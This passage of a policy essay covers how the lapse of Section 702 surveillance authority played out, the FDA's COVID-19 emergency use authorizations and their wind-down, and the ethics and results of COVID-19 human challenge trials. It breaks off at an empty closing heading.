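The agencies did not have to stop when the law lapsed, because a transition clause in the 2008 Act keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" in force at the repeal valid until its own expiry date. The surveillance court had approved new one-year certifications on 17 March 2026, five weeks before the law was first due to expire. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027 Even if the Statute* (2026) used this clause to rebut claims that the programme would "go dark" in June.

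Some commentators wondered whether companies would keep cooperating under a law that had lapsed. A 2008 precedent suggests that they must. Yahoo was resisting a directive issued under the Protect America Act when that Act lapsed. The surveillance court held that a similar transition clause kept the directive valid, and ordered Yahoo to comply. Congress later strengthened the clause. Companies that refuse now face fines of at least $250,000 a day. Complying also keeps them protected from lawsuits.

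When the certifications expire in March 2027, the government will generally need a court order for each target under the 1978 rules. Many current targets would probably not qualify, because the government would have to show that each was a foreign power or an agent of one.

The clause sensibly keeps a missed vote from cutting off the surveillance of a terrorist overnight. But it also lets officials postpone the effect of a sunset by up to a year by renewing the court's approval shortly before the deadline, as they did in 2024 and 2026. The clause attached to Section 215 was looser in one respect, because it let the FBI keep using the expired power in any investigation that had begun before March 2020, however long it lasted.

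A sunset is supposed to force supporters of a power to justify it again, because the power will end if they fail. The transition clause weakened that pressure by letting surveillance continue for nine months after the vote. Yet in June it also helped opponents, who could reject the extension without being responsible for an immediate loss of intelligence, and it gave Congress time to demand changes.

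Some supporters looked for a way around Congress. On 6 June the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Depending on its terms, such an order could bring back the arrangement of 2001, in which the President alone authorised surveillance that the statute did not allow.

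The programme now depends on a March court opinion that the public cannot read. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported on 24 September that the legal deadline for releasing it had passed almost two weeks earlier. On 24 November EPIC sued for the opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems". Congress is debating whether to renew the power while the opinion, the most recent independent judgment of how the agencies use it, remains secret.

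### The attempt to renew through the defence bill

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and the new Congress meets in January. Supporters of Section 702 want to act before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the plan was to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress used the same method in December 2023 to extend the programme for four months.

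The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress in November that delay would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. But the certifications run until 17 March, so a vote in January or February would come in time. Himes, who again supports renewal, gave a political reason for hurrying, saying that "a very different 702" would emerge if the decision waited until early 2027, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026).

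The Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose adding the renewal to the defence bill without a proper debate and vote. Wyden also opposes a renewal without major reforms. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving real reform (*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal this year.

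As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702. If they leave it out, the new Congress will have about ten weeks to decide before the court's certifications expire.

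## Emergency authorization of COVID-19 products and its end

Congress set no end date for the declarations that allow emergency use authorizations (EUAs), unlike Section 702, which lapses unless Congress votes to renew it. Alex Azar, then the health secretary, issued the first declaration for COVID-19 on 4 February 2020, and the last is due to end in June 2027.

Parasidis and colleagues count more than 400 COVID-19 emergency use authorizations (EUAs) in the first 13 months, for products ranging from masks and ventilators to drugs and vaccines. The legal standard for an EUA is so low that the FDA could decide how much more evidence to require, and in 2020 it required very different amounts for hydroxychloroquine, antibody tests, convalescent plasma and vaccines.

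### Hydroxychloroquine

On 28 March 2020 the FDA authorised two old malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, for hospital patients with COVID-19. The evidence came from a randomised pilot study of 30 people, which found little or no effect, and a non-randomised study of 36 people. Doctors already knew that both drugs could cause dangerous heart rhythms. President Trump had promoted them as safe and effective nine days earlier.

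Doctors could already prescribe the drugs without an EUA, because the FDA had long ago approved them for other diseases. But the EUA let the government distribute them from its emergency stockpile and offered manufacturers and doctors protection from lawsuits. The federal agency that develops and buys emergency medicines formally requested the EUA. Its director, Rick Bright, later said in a whistleblower complaint that his superiors had ordered him to make the request. He said he complied to stop a plan by health department leaders to make the drugs available much more widely. The FDA could have refused, because the law never requires it to issue an EUA.

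The excitement also distorted research. *Back to WHAT?* quotes the ethicists Alex John London and Jonathan Kimmelman, who counted more than 18 hydroxychloroquine trials registered in North America by late April. These trials planned to enrol more than 75,000 patients to test nearly the same idea, and competed with each other for participants.

The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. By then it had concluded that the recommended doses were unlikely to stop the virus, and it was receiving reports of serious heart problems. It also had the results of a large randomised trial in Britain, which found no benefit.

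### The RECOVERY trial

That trial, called RECOVERY, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, the day Trump promoted hydroxychloroquine. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford had drafted the plan only nine days earlier. The investigators cut paperwork, but an ethics committee and the British medicines regulator still reviewed the plan, and patients still had to consent, or have a representative consent for them if they were too ill.

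The investigators designed the trial for hospitals that expected to be overwhelmed. A doctor entered a few details about a patient on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of several drugs. Staff filled in one short form when the patient died or went home, or after 28 days, and national health records supplied much of the remaining data. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which required no interpretation. The investigators could drop a drug that failed and add a new one without starting another trial.

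On 5 June they announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. In the full results, 27% of the 1,561 patients assigned to the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25% of the 3,155 who received usual care. Eleven days later they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for decades, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those assigned to it died, compared with 41% of those assigned to usual care. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, the figures were 23% and 26%. Patients who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have been harmed.

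RECOVERY determined whether hydroxychloroquine worked 78 days after enrolling its first patient, while the American authorisation lasted 79 days without settling the question. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the United States, because Britain has a single national health service and its chief medical officers had urged hospitals to enrol patients and avoid unproven treatments outside trials. American hospitals had no equivalent system. COVID-19 was also so common and deadly that thousands of patients reached the main outcome within weeks. A trial for a rarer or slower illness could not have moved as fast. But doctors did have time for a proper trial for COVID-19, as the AZT trial had already suggested for AIDS.

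### Antibody tests

The FDA's decision on antibody tests followed criticism that the agency had been too strict. In early February it authorised a test for the virus itself, developed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). At most eight of the 50 public health laboratories that received the test could get it to work. The CDC took eight days to announce the problem and weeks to fix it. Meanwhile, the FDA required laboratories that had developed their own tests to apply for EUAs, though some legal scholars thought it had no authority to do so. China had five commercial tests on the market by the end of January. This was the clearest case in the pandemic of a safeguard doing harm, because the virus spread while American laboratories waited for a working test or for permission to use their own.

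The FDA then went to the other extreme and, on 16 March, let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without any review. The companies only had to validate the tests themselves, notify the agency and state on the label that the FDA had not reviewed them. Many people wanted the tests because they hoped antibodies would show who could safely return to work. Azar also pressed the FDA that spring and summer to loosen its control of coronavirus tests, according to a news report that Parasidis and colleagues quote.

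A large number of inaccurate antibody tests soon went on sale, many of them much less than 95% accurate. Even a 95% accurate test can mislead when few people have been infected. Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have had the virus, and that a test gives the right result 95% of the time for both the infected and the uninfected. It will correctly identify about 48 of the 50, but it will also give a positive result to about 48 of the other 950. Half of those who test positive will therefore be wrongly told they have had the virus, and some of them may stop taking precautions.

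In late April the FDA issued a blanket authorisation for antibody tests that passed an independent check. In May it told manufacturers to submit their data, and in July it revoked the blanket authorisation "to protect the public health" and required a separate application for each test. Two senior FDA officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later admitted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the March policy had been flawed.

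In August 2020, the US health department announced, over strong objections from the FDA, that the agency would no longer review tests that laboratories developed for their own use, whether for COVID-19 or anything else. The FDA's power over such tests had been disputed for years, and the department used the pandemic to settle the dispute by posting a paragraph on its website. It withdrew the policy in November 2021, under a new president.

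### Convalescent plasma

Convalescent plasma is the liquid part of blood from people who have recovered from a disease, and it contains their antibodies. By 17 August 2020, American hospitals had given it to more than 97,000 COVID-19 patients through a programme led by the Mayo Clinic. In a preliminary analysis of some 35,000 of them, 8.7% of those who received plasma within three days of diagnosis died within a week, compared with 11.9% of those who received it later. But every patient had received plasma, so the study could not show whether plasma was better than no plasma. Patients treated early may also have differed from the others in ways that affected their chances of survival.

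Francis Collins and Anthony Fauci, who led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its infectious disease institute, advised the FDA to be cautious. They worried, among other things, that an EUA would make it harder to recruit patients for proper trials, since few people will risk being assigned to a placebo when they can ask for the treatment. Trump said that "deep state" officials were delaying plasma to hurt his chances of re-election. On 23 August, the eve of the Republican convention, the FDA issued the EUA without new evidence that plasma worked.

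At the announcement, Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, said plasma would have saved 35 out of every 100 people sick with COVID-19. He had confused a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one. If a treatment cuts the death rate from 12% to 8%, it lowers the risk of dying by a third but saves only four patients in every 100. In the Mayo study, patients treated early had about three fewer deaths per 100 than those treated late. Hahn corrected himself the next day, though Parasidis and colleagues note that his correction did not match the data either.

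Researchers did find it hard to recruit patients for the trials. In March 2021 the NIH stopped its study of emergency department patients because plasma made no significant difference. RECOVERY had stopped testing plasma that January, and in its full results 24% of patients died within 28 days, with or without plasma. With about 11,500 patients, it settled a question that the American programme had left open after treating 97,000. The plasma itself probably did little harm to most of those 97,000 people, and the greater loss was that doctors learned so little from treating them.

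### The two-month rule for vaccines

In an August 2020 poll, 78% of Americans, including more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans, thought politics was driving the vaccine approval process more than science was. The government had committed billions of dollars to buying vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and Trump wanted one before the election on 3 November.

The FDA demanded much more than the law required. Its main new condition was that companies follow volunteers for a median of two months after their final dose, so at least half had to be observed for that long. The wait allowed time for serious reactions to appear, which with vaccines has usually happened within about six weeks, and would help show whether protection lasted beyond the first few weeks. The rule made a decision before the election practically impossible. Pfizer had begun its main trial on 27 July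 and gave its two doses three weeks apart, so half of its volunteers could not reach two months until November.

Hahn described the stricter standard to a Senate committee in late September. Within hours the White House asked the FDA to justify it, and Trump said he might overrule the agency. In early October the White House blocked the guidance, saying there was "no clinical or medical reason" for it and that vaccine companies had objected.

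The FDA found another way to publish its standard. An advisory committee of outside experts was due to discuss COVID-19 vaccines on 22 October, in a meeting that the law required to be public. The agency included in the meeting papers a summary of the advice it had already given to individual companies, which contained most of the blocked guidance. On 6 October the White House gave way and the FDA released the guidance itself, which Trump called "just another political hit job!"

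Several things helped the rule survive. The companies already knew what the FDA expected, so blocking the document could not hide the rule from them. Seven former commissioners, appointed by presidents of both parties, had publicly accused the administration of undermining the agency, and eight of its senior career officials had published a defence of its independence. The manufacturers had promised to meet high standards because they needed people to trust their vaccines. The FDA had also set the rule before anyone knew the results, so nobody could easily accuse it of favouring or hurting a particular product.

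In November Pfizer and Moderna reported that their vaccines had reduced cases of COVID-19 by about 95%. The advisory committee voted 17 to 4 in favour of Pfizer's vaccine on 10 December. The next morning the White House reportedly told Hahn to authorise it by the end of the day or resign, and the FDA issued the EUA that evening. The agency denied that the pressure had affected its decision. The two months of observation were already complete, so the threat could have brought the decision forward only by hours or days.

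The two-month rule helped delay the Pfizer vaccine in the United States. Britain authorised it on 2 December, nine days earlier, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of COVID-19 each day. The FDA also took longer because it reviewed the data more closely than the British regulator did. Fauci said at first that Britain had rushed, then apologised.

The rule also left important questions open. The guidance did not require proof that a vaccine prevented severe illness or death, and the trials did not test whether vaccinated people could still spread the virus without symptoms. Only 153 of the more than 40,000 volunteers in Pfizer's trial were aged 16 or 17. A trial of 40,000 people cannot reliably detect a reaction that affects one person in 100,000. Monitoring after authorisation was meant to find such reactions. It detected rare blood clots in six women among nearly seven million recipients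 of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and American officials paused its use in April 2021.

Marion Gruber, who headed the FDA's vaccine office, had worried that volunteers in the placebo group might leave the trials if they could get a vaccine elsewhere, making it impossible to compare the two groups over several years. She suggested giving people early access through a programme for experimental treatments rather than through emergency use authorizations. The FDA chose the authorizations, and the companies soon offered the vaccine to their placebo groups. Millions of people were protected sooner, but researchers lost much of the long-term comparison.

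### Research exceptionalism and its critics

London and Kimmelman had set out the general argument against weaker standards, which they called research exceptionalism, in *Science* in April 2020. Kimmelman defined the term in Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* as "making exceptions to well-established standards of research design, ethics and reporting". They argued that a crisis makes research harder to carry out but does not make a drug's effects easier to see. A poorly designed study is as misleading in a pandemic as at any other time, and more people will act on its results.

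London and Kimmelman asked that every trial meet five conditions, even in an emergency. It should address an important gap in knowledge, have a rigorous design, and have a realistic chance of finishing while the answer is still useful. The researchers should also follow a preregistered analysis plan and report the results completely and promptly. According to Simmons's summary in *COVID-19 Treatments* (2020), they advised health agencies to favour large trials that test several treatments side by side, as RECOVERY did, and doctors to resist running small studies without control groups. They also wanted regulators to avoid "granting emergency use authorization for interventions whose clinical merits remain to be established" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *Panics, Crises and Health Research Ethics*, 2020).

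*Scientific quality of COVID-19 and SARS CoV-2 publications* found that early COVID-19 papers in the three leading medical journals were of lower quality than other research in the same journals.

The best argument for acting on weak evidence is that withholding a treatment is also a decision, and patients can die as a result. The philosopher Richard Chappell argued during the pandemic that policymakers should weigh every possible result of a policy by its probability, and that high uncertainty alone is no reason to reject a policy. A doctor whose patient will probably die within a week cannot wait three months for a trial. If a drug is cheap and fairly safe, even a modest chance that it works may justify using it.

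Stronger evidence later supported some of the FDA's emergency authorisations. In November 2020 it authorised laboratory-made antibodies for people with mild or moderate COVID-19 who were at high risk of severe illness. The trials were small and had not shown that the drugs prevented deaths, and critics called the data sparse. In February 2021 the FDA authorised a combination of two such antibodies, which a larger trial then found reduced the risk of hospital admission or death by 87% in high-risk patients. Strictly following London and Kimmelman's advice might have kept these drugs from people they would have saved.

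Without a trial, doctors in March 2020 could not have known that giving dexamethasone to every patient on a ventilator would save lives and that giving hydroxychloroquine would save nobody. A doctor who gave either drug that month would have been reasoning in the same way. Three months later, RECOVERY proved that dexamethasone worked. Doctors who used it before then might also have given it to patients who did not need oxygen, which may have left those patients worse off.

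Chappell's method also depends on knowing the probabilities, which is hardest at the start of a crisis. If millions of lives could be saved, almost any treatment with some chance of working can seem worth pursuing. But patients, researchers and money are limited, and every trial of one drug leaves fewer of them for others. The hydroxychloroquine trials took resources from other drugs because people asked only whether hydroxychloroquine might work, not whether it was more promising than the alternatives.

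Forecasts of a project's social value also have a poor record. In 1984 researchers expected to be testing an AIDS vaccine within two or three years, and there is still no effective one. By April 2020 scientists were developing 115 COVID-19 vaccines. Any of them might have ended the pandemic, but four developers received the great majority of the orders on the open market. Once a few vaccines worked well, the others were worth much less. Using the value of a successful vaccine to justify relaxing the rules for each of the 115 projects would therefore have counted the same lives many times.

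The value of a study's results is an even weaker reason to relax the rules on consent or the right to leave the study. These rules protect people from being used for the benefit of others, so a large benefit to others cannot by itself justify removing them. They were also written in response to abuses in earlier emergencies. Speeding up the work of ethics committees, as many countries did, is much easier to justify. But if a committee can properly review a COVID-19 study in a week, cancer patients may ask why it takes months to review studies of their disease.

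Most official guidance in the pandemic observed this distinction. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* found that the guidance mostly relied on established principles, while allowing committees to meet online and researchers to obtain consent without meeting patients in person. These emergency measures have since become normal practice, which is harmless as long as patients still understand what they are agreeing to.

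### Why the authorisations outlived the emergency

The Biden administration ended the COVID-19 public health emergency on 11 May 2023, but the EUAs continued. FDA's *FAQs* explain that the two rest on different laws. A public health emergency lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it, and secretaries had renewed this one every three months since January 2020. The EUA declarations had no such deadline. In March 2023, the secretary had amended the finding behind the COVID-19 declarations to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one, and COVID-19 has that potential in almost any year.

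The rules therefore made it easy to leave the declarations in place, because they stayed in force without renewal, whereas someone had to renew the public health emergency four times a year and defend the decision. Ending the declarations would also take products away from people who used them, and, as with accelerated approval, companies already selling a product had less reason to pay for further studies. The FDA was still publishing notices about emergency devices in January 2026, such as *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19; Availability* (2026). COVID-19 is not unusual in this respect, since the FDA's current list of emergency use authorizations for drugs includes an injector for nerve agent poisoning that it first authorized in April 2017.

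The vaccine authorisations ended first, in August 2025, for plainly political reasons. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was health secretary by then, had petitioned the FDA in 2021 to rescind them, NewsNation reports. There was a good case for ending the vaccines' emergency status, because Pfizer's and Moderna's had received full approval for adults in 2021 and 2022. But Kennedy presented the decision as more than routine, saying the authorisations had been "used to justify broad mandates on the general public", in a post quoted in pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals*.

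On the same day, the FDA approved updated vaccines only for people over 65 and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Pfizer's approval began at age five, and younger children could no longer get its vaccine under an EUA. Kennedy said that anyone who wanted a vaccine could still get one after consulting a doctor. The FDA kept to the same groups when it approved new versions in August 2026, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*. Ending the EUAs restored the ordinary standard of evidence but did not require the FDA to narrow who could be vaccinated. Announcing both decisions together made it hard to support one without seeming to support the other.

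The decision to end emergency use of drugs and devices came almost a year later, on 29 June 2026, when Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified it. The three declarations for tests, respirators and other devices will end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027. Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the department's main reason was that approved COVID-19 treatments are now widely available. The department also said that reliance on emergency products had declined, Respiratory Therapy reports. Both reasons are sound, but they would have been sound well before 2026.

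The delay between decision and effect is meant to prevent sudden shortages. FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* say that the agency does not intend to object if a company keeps selling a device after 26 December, provided the agency has accepted the company's application for ordinary clearance or approval by then and has not yet decided on it. Drug companies have until the following June to obtain approval. Patients whose medicines have never been approved have the most to lose. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* list Pemgarda, an antibody that helps protect people whose immune systems respond poorly to vaccines, and Lagevrio, an antiviral for high-risk adults who cannot use the alternatives. Paxlovid, the best-known COVID-19 pill, has been fully approved for adults since 2023 but not for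 teenagers.

When the last declaration ends, COVID-19 products will again have to meet the ordinary standard of evidence, more than seven years after the FDA first relaxed it. Emergency authorization will remain available for other emergencies. In August 2026, for example, Kennedy issued a declaration on battlefield pain drugs.

Some of the legal immunity for COVID-19 products will last even longer. On the day he issued the first EUA declaration, Azar gave the products' makers and users broad immunity from lawsuits. Parasidis and colleagues explain that an injured person can sue only over wilful misconduct, which is almost impossible to prove. Other injured people must apply to a federal compensation programme within a year of receiving the product. By 2020 the programme had paid only about a tenth of the claims it had received over other emergency products. One man had a growth the size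 of a baseball on his arm after a swine flu vaccination. The programme rejected his claim because he had just missed the deadline after struggling to find out how to apply. In December 2024 the health department extended some of the COVID-19 immunity through 2029, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *Certain PREP Act liability protections for COVID-19 countermeasures extended through 2029*.

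## COVID-19 challenge trials

Pfizer's main vaccine trial needed more than 40,000 volunteers because researchers had to wait for some of them to catch COVID-19 in everyday life. In a challenge trial, researchers give healthy volunteers either a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them all to the disease. In March 2020 a bioethicist and two epidemiologists proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines this way, which they thought could save many thousands of lives without violating the volunteers' rights.

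### Why fewer volunteers are enough

If 1% of unvaccinated people catch a disease during an ordinary field trial, researchers who want to see 100 cases in the placebo group must put 10,000 people in it and wait for months. In a challenge trial with 50 people on a placebo, there would be 40 cases within days if the virus infected 80% of them. If only 10 of 50 vaccinated volunteers became infected, the vaccine probably worked. But a trial of 100 people cannot detect rare side effects, and one that admits only young, healthy people cannot show directly that a vaccine protects older people.

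Government doctors deliberately infected American prisoners during the Second World War, but researchers have used the method more ethically in recent decades. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, reports that tens of thousands of consenting adults have taken part in challenge studies over the past 50 years, overseen by ethics committees. The studies helped speed up the development of vaccines against typhoid and cholera.

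### The proposal of March 2020

*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed first finding a dose of the virus that infected most unvaccinated volunteers without making them sicker than people who caught it naturally. Researchers would then give about 100 healthy people aged 20 to 45 a vaccine or a placebo, allow time for immunity to develop, and expose them all to the virus. The volunteers would stay in isolation until they could no longer infect anyone. Some experimental vaccines against related coronaviruses had made the disease worse in animals, so researchers would expose small groups in turn and stop at the first strong sign of this.

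If the vaccine worked, a second study would give it to at least 3,000 more people, including older people and those with chronic illnesses, mainly to look for short-term side effects. This study would take several months, but nobody would have to wait for its volunteers to catch the virus. Together, the two studies would replace the usual large final trial, and a vaccine might reach the public several months sooner.

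Eyal and colleagues defended the risk by comparing the volunteers to firefighters, living organ donors and healthy people who test new drugs for side effects. They argued that adults may accept danger for the benefit of others if they understand it and agree freely, and that the extra danger would be small. The volunteers would be at low risk of severe illness, the vaccine might protect some of them, and they would have close monitoring and priority for scarce hospital care. Better treatments might be available by the time of the trials. Researchers would also recruit in places where the virus was spreading fast, so many volunteers would probably have caught it anyway.

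The argument that challenge trials add little risk is in tension with the argument that they are faster. Where a virus is spreading fast, an ordinary trial also produces an answer quickly, because more of its volunteers fall ill. A challenge trial saves the most time where the virus is rare, but volunteers there would probably have stayed well if they had not taken part. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* records that some researchers feared in 2020 that lockdowns would leave too few infections for field trials. If that had happened, challenge trials would have been more useful, but it would have been harder to argue that they added little risk.

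### The campaign and the WHO criteria

In early 2020, the British government's Vaccine Taskforce asked a group of institutions to prepare for challenge trials, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies* (Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues, 2026). A new organisation called 1Day Sooner campaigned for the trials on behalf of people willing to volunteer for them. On 14 October 2020 it published an open letter to the British health authorities with more than 100 signatories, including 15 Nobel laureates. *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* presents two British studies as a response to this letter. The letter may have strengthened political support, but it did not start the work, because the Taskforce's request came first.

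The World Health Organization (WHO) released eight ethical criteria on 6 May 2020, all of which a challenge study had to meet, according to *Public health round-up*. They covered scientific justification, the balance of benefits and risks, public consultation, coordination with other research, the choice of site, the choice of volunteers, expert review and informed consent.

The WHO working group was more cautious than Eyal and colleagues. It suggested limiting the first studies to healthy people aged 18 to 30 and infecting them one at a time. It wanted a specialised independent committee to review each study, in addition to any local committee, and it wanted researchers to test whether volunteers understood the risks. It also excluded people whose high risk of infection resulted from social injustice, since recruiting them would exploit a disadvantage they should not have had. This exclusion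 greatly restricts the argument that volunteers would have caught the virus anyway, because poor housing and unsafe jobs were common causes of high risk in 2020.

### The objections

In March 2020 doctors had known about COVID-19 for only about three months, so nobody could tell volunteers what it might do to the body over a year or more. Jamrozik and colleagues acknowledged that the uncertainty was greater than in most challenge studies, but pointed out that accepted studies of malaria and influenza had also led to rare, severe and unexpected complications. Researchers could tell volunteers what they did not know, which would make the consent honest but would not reduce the harm if the disease had lasting effects.

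Critics also objected that doctors had no reliable way to treat volunteers who became seriously ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* contrasts COVID-19 with typhoid, which scientists have studied for decades and doctors can treat with antibiotics. The WHO working group replied that ethics committees already approve challenge studies of dengue and the common cold, which have no specific cure. A cure is therefore not an absolute requirement, but colds rarely kill anyone, and researchers have been infecting volunteers with dengue since the first half of the twentieth century. Choosing volunteers who were unlikely to become seriously ill was the better safeguard.

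Pressure on volunteers was a third concern. Health workers and scientists understood the disease unusually well, but might feel that their employers or colleagues expected them to take part. Money could also sway people who had lost work in the pandemic. Several thousand pounds is a strong inducement to a 20-year-old without a job, even though nobody in these studies was hoping for parole, as the men at Stateville had been. Researchers can reduce these pressures by recruiting outside their own institutions and paying volunteers for their time rather than for the risk they take.

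The most damaging doubt was whether the trials would save time. The philosopher Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that supporters needed grounds to expect that a successful study would get vaccines to people sooner, not just that it could. Researchers first had to manufacture a suitable virus, build secure quarantine facilities and find a dose. Regulators then had to accept the results in place of a field trial. The WHO working group therefore wanted researchers to consult regulators and estimate how much sooner a vaccine would arrive.

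### A worked example

Supporters found the case for challenge trials compelling partly because the expected harm to volunteers was small, though the case also depended on how much time the trials would save. Jamrozik and colleagues give a death rate of about 0.03% and a hospitalisation rate of about 1% for infected people aged 18 to 30, including those with health conditions. If researchers infected all 100 volunteers in a trial and the vaccine protected none of them, the expected number of deaths would be 100 × 0.0003 = 0.03, or roughly a 3% chance that one volunteer would die. About one would need hospital treatment.

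Evans put the worldwide death toll at over 500,000 by July 2020, or roughly 80,000 a month over the first half of the year. A vaccine that arrived a month sooner would prevent only some of a month's deaths, because it takes time to make and distribute. If it prevented a tenth of them, that would be about 8,000 deaths.

| Chance that the trial brings the vaccine a month sooner | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths among volunteers |
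|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8,000 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 80 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.03 |

Even a 1% chance of saving a month makes the expected benefit more than 2,000 times the expected loss of life. The estimated death rate could be wrong, since Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues (2020) warned in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* that the evidence on risk was changing quickly and that experts disputed some of it. But even if the healthy volunteers were ten times more likely to die than assumed, the expected number of deaths would be only 0.3, and the expected benefit would still be far larger than the expected loss.

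But if other trials will finish first, the volunteers take the same risk without bringing the vaccine any sooner, so the benefit in this calculation is zero. The calculation also omits lasting illness, the volunteers needed to find the right dose, and the possibility that a volunteer's death would frighten people away from vaccines. A favourable ratio should not be enough to approve a study, since almost any vaccine research would have one in a pandemic. For that reason, ethicists also discuss an upper limit on the risk to each volunteer, however many others might benefit.

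### The British study

Imperial College London led the first COVID-19 challenge study, which began on 6 March 2021 at the Royal Free Hospital in London with more than $45 million of government money. Britain had authorised Pfizer's vaccine three months earlier, so the study could no longer speed up the arrival of a first vaccine, the main benefit supporters had promised in 2020.

The study aimed to find a safe dose for later trials and to observe an infection from the start. It did not test a vaccine. Trender, Hellyer and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*, describe how it worked. The researchers recruited 36 healthy people aged 18 to 30 who had no record of infection or vaccination, and screened them for known risk factors with blood tests, chest X-rays, heart scans and breathing tests. A specially convened ethics committee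 approved the study, and an independent board monitored its safety data. All the volunteers consented in writing and received up to £4,565 for their time and inconvenience, a figure based partly on the national living wage.

Staff put drops containing the virus into each volunteer's nose. They used the lowest dose that laboratories could measure in cell cultures, according to *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics*. As a precaution, six of the first volunteers received the antiviral drug remdesivir before anyone knew whether they would fall ill. The volunteers stayed in quarantine for at least 14 days afterwards and left only when tests on two consecutive days found no virus.

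The researchers excluded two volunteers from the main analysis because they had developed antibodies before the exposure. Eighteen of the other 34 developed a sustained infection. Of these, 17 had mild illness and one had no symptoms. Nobody needed oxygen or hospital treatment. Kalimuddin and colleagues report that nearly all the infected volunteers lost their sense of smell, but that it had recovered or greatly improved within six months.

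Trender and colleagues followed the volunteers for a year and had them repeat 11 short computer tests of memory, reasoning and reaction time. Every volunteer in the analysis attended all five visits. Compared with their own scores before exposure, the infected volunteers did worse than the uninfected ones. The gap averaged about 0.4 standard deviations across the tests, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who outperforms only a third of the population. The researchers had expected the gap to disappear within a year, but it was still present at the end of the follow-up.

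None of the volunteers reported lasting problems with memory or thinking, although nobody asked them about this directly. The groups were small and not randomized, so other differences could explain part of the gap. But Trender and colleagues note that a study of more than 112,000 people in England found deficits of a similar size after COVID-19. Critics' warnings about unknown long-term effects therefore had some merit, even though the effect was too subtle for the volunteers to notice.

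The study showed how soon rapid tests detect an infection, and Kalimuddin and colleagues credit it with influencing British policy on how often people should test themselves. This may have justified a small risk to 36 informed adults, but the benefit was much smaller than the one cited in the 2020 argument, which was saving thousands of lives.

### Later COVID-19 challenge studies

In May 2021 researchers at Oxford began recruiting people who had already had COVID-19 to find a dose that would infect about half of them, so that they could test new vaccines in a population already exposed to the virus. In *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024) report that they gave 36 volunteers doses up to 10,000 times as large as the one in the first study. None developed a sustained infection, though five had traces of a brief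 one, and there were no serious adverse events. Fourteen later caught the Omicron variant in everyday life.

The volunteers were well protected against the original strain, but the circulating virus had changed. Vaccination also spread so quickly that the researchers ran out of unvaccinated people to recruit and had to admit vaccinated ones. By the time they had finished testing different doses of the virus, their strain was of little use for testing vaccines.

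Safety was easier to manage than in the first study because antibody treatments, and later Paxlovid, were available. At first the researchers treated anyone who tested positive twice in a row, even if they felt well. After good safety results in both studies, they reserved treatment for people with warning signs beyond a mild cold, and nobody needed it for that reason.

A Singapore study using the Delta variant was still running in June 2025, when researchers there discussed it at a symposium. Organisers found volunteers more willing than before, because most Singaporeans had already had COVID-19 and thought the risk was low. In Britain, Imperial College London is recruiting vaccinated people aged 18 to 50 for a study using a recent Omicron strain, and offers them up to £3,935. MUSICC, the international consortium behind the study, announced recruitment in August 2026. The immediate aim is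 to find a suitable dose of the virus. Trials of new vaccines would follow, according to Oxford University Hospitals' *COVHIC003*. The consortium hopes for vaccines that stop people from catching and spreading the virus, which existing ones do not do reliably.

More than five years after the first volunteer received the virus, researchers are still looking for a dose to use in vaccine trials. This suggests that supporters of challenge trials underestimated how much preparation a new and changing virus requires. A challenge trial might still have helped in 2020, since an earlier start might have saved some time.

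### Whether anyone suspended a norm

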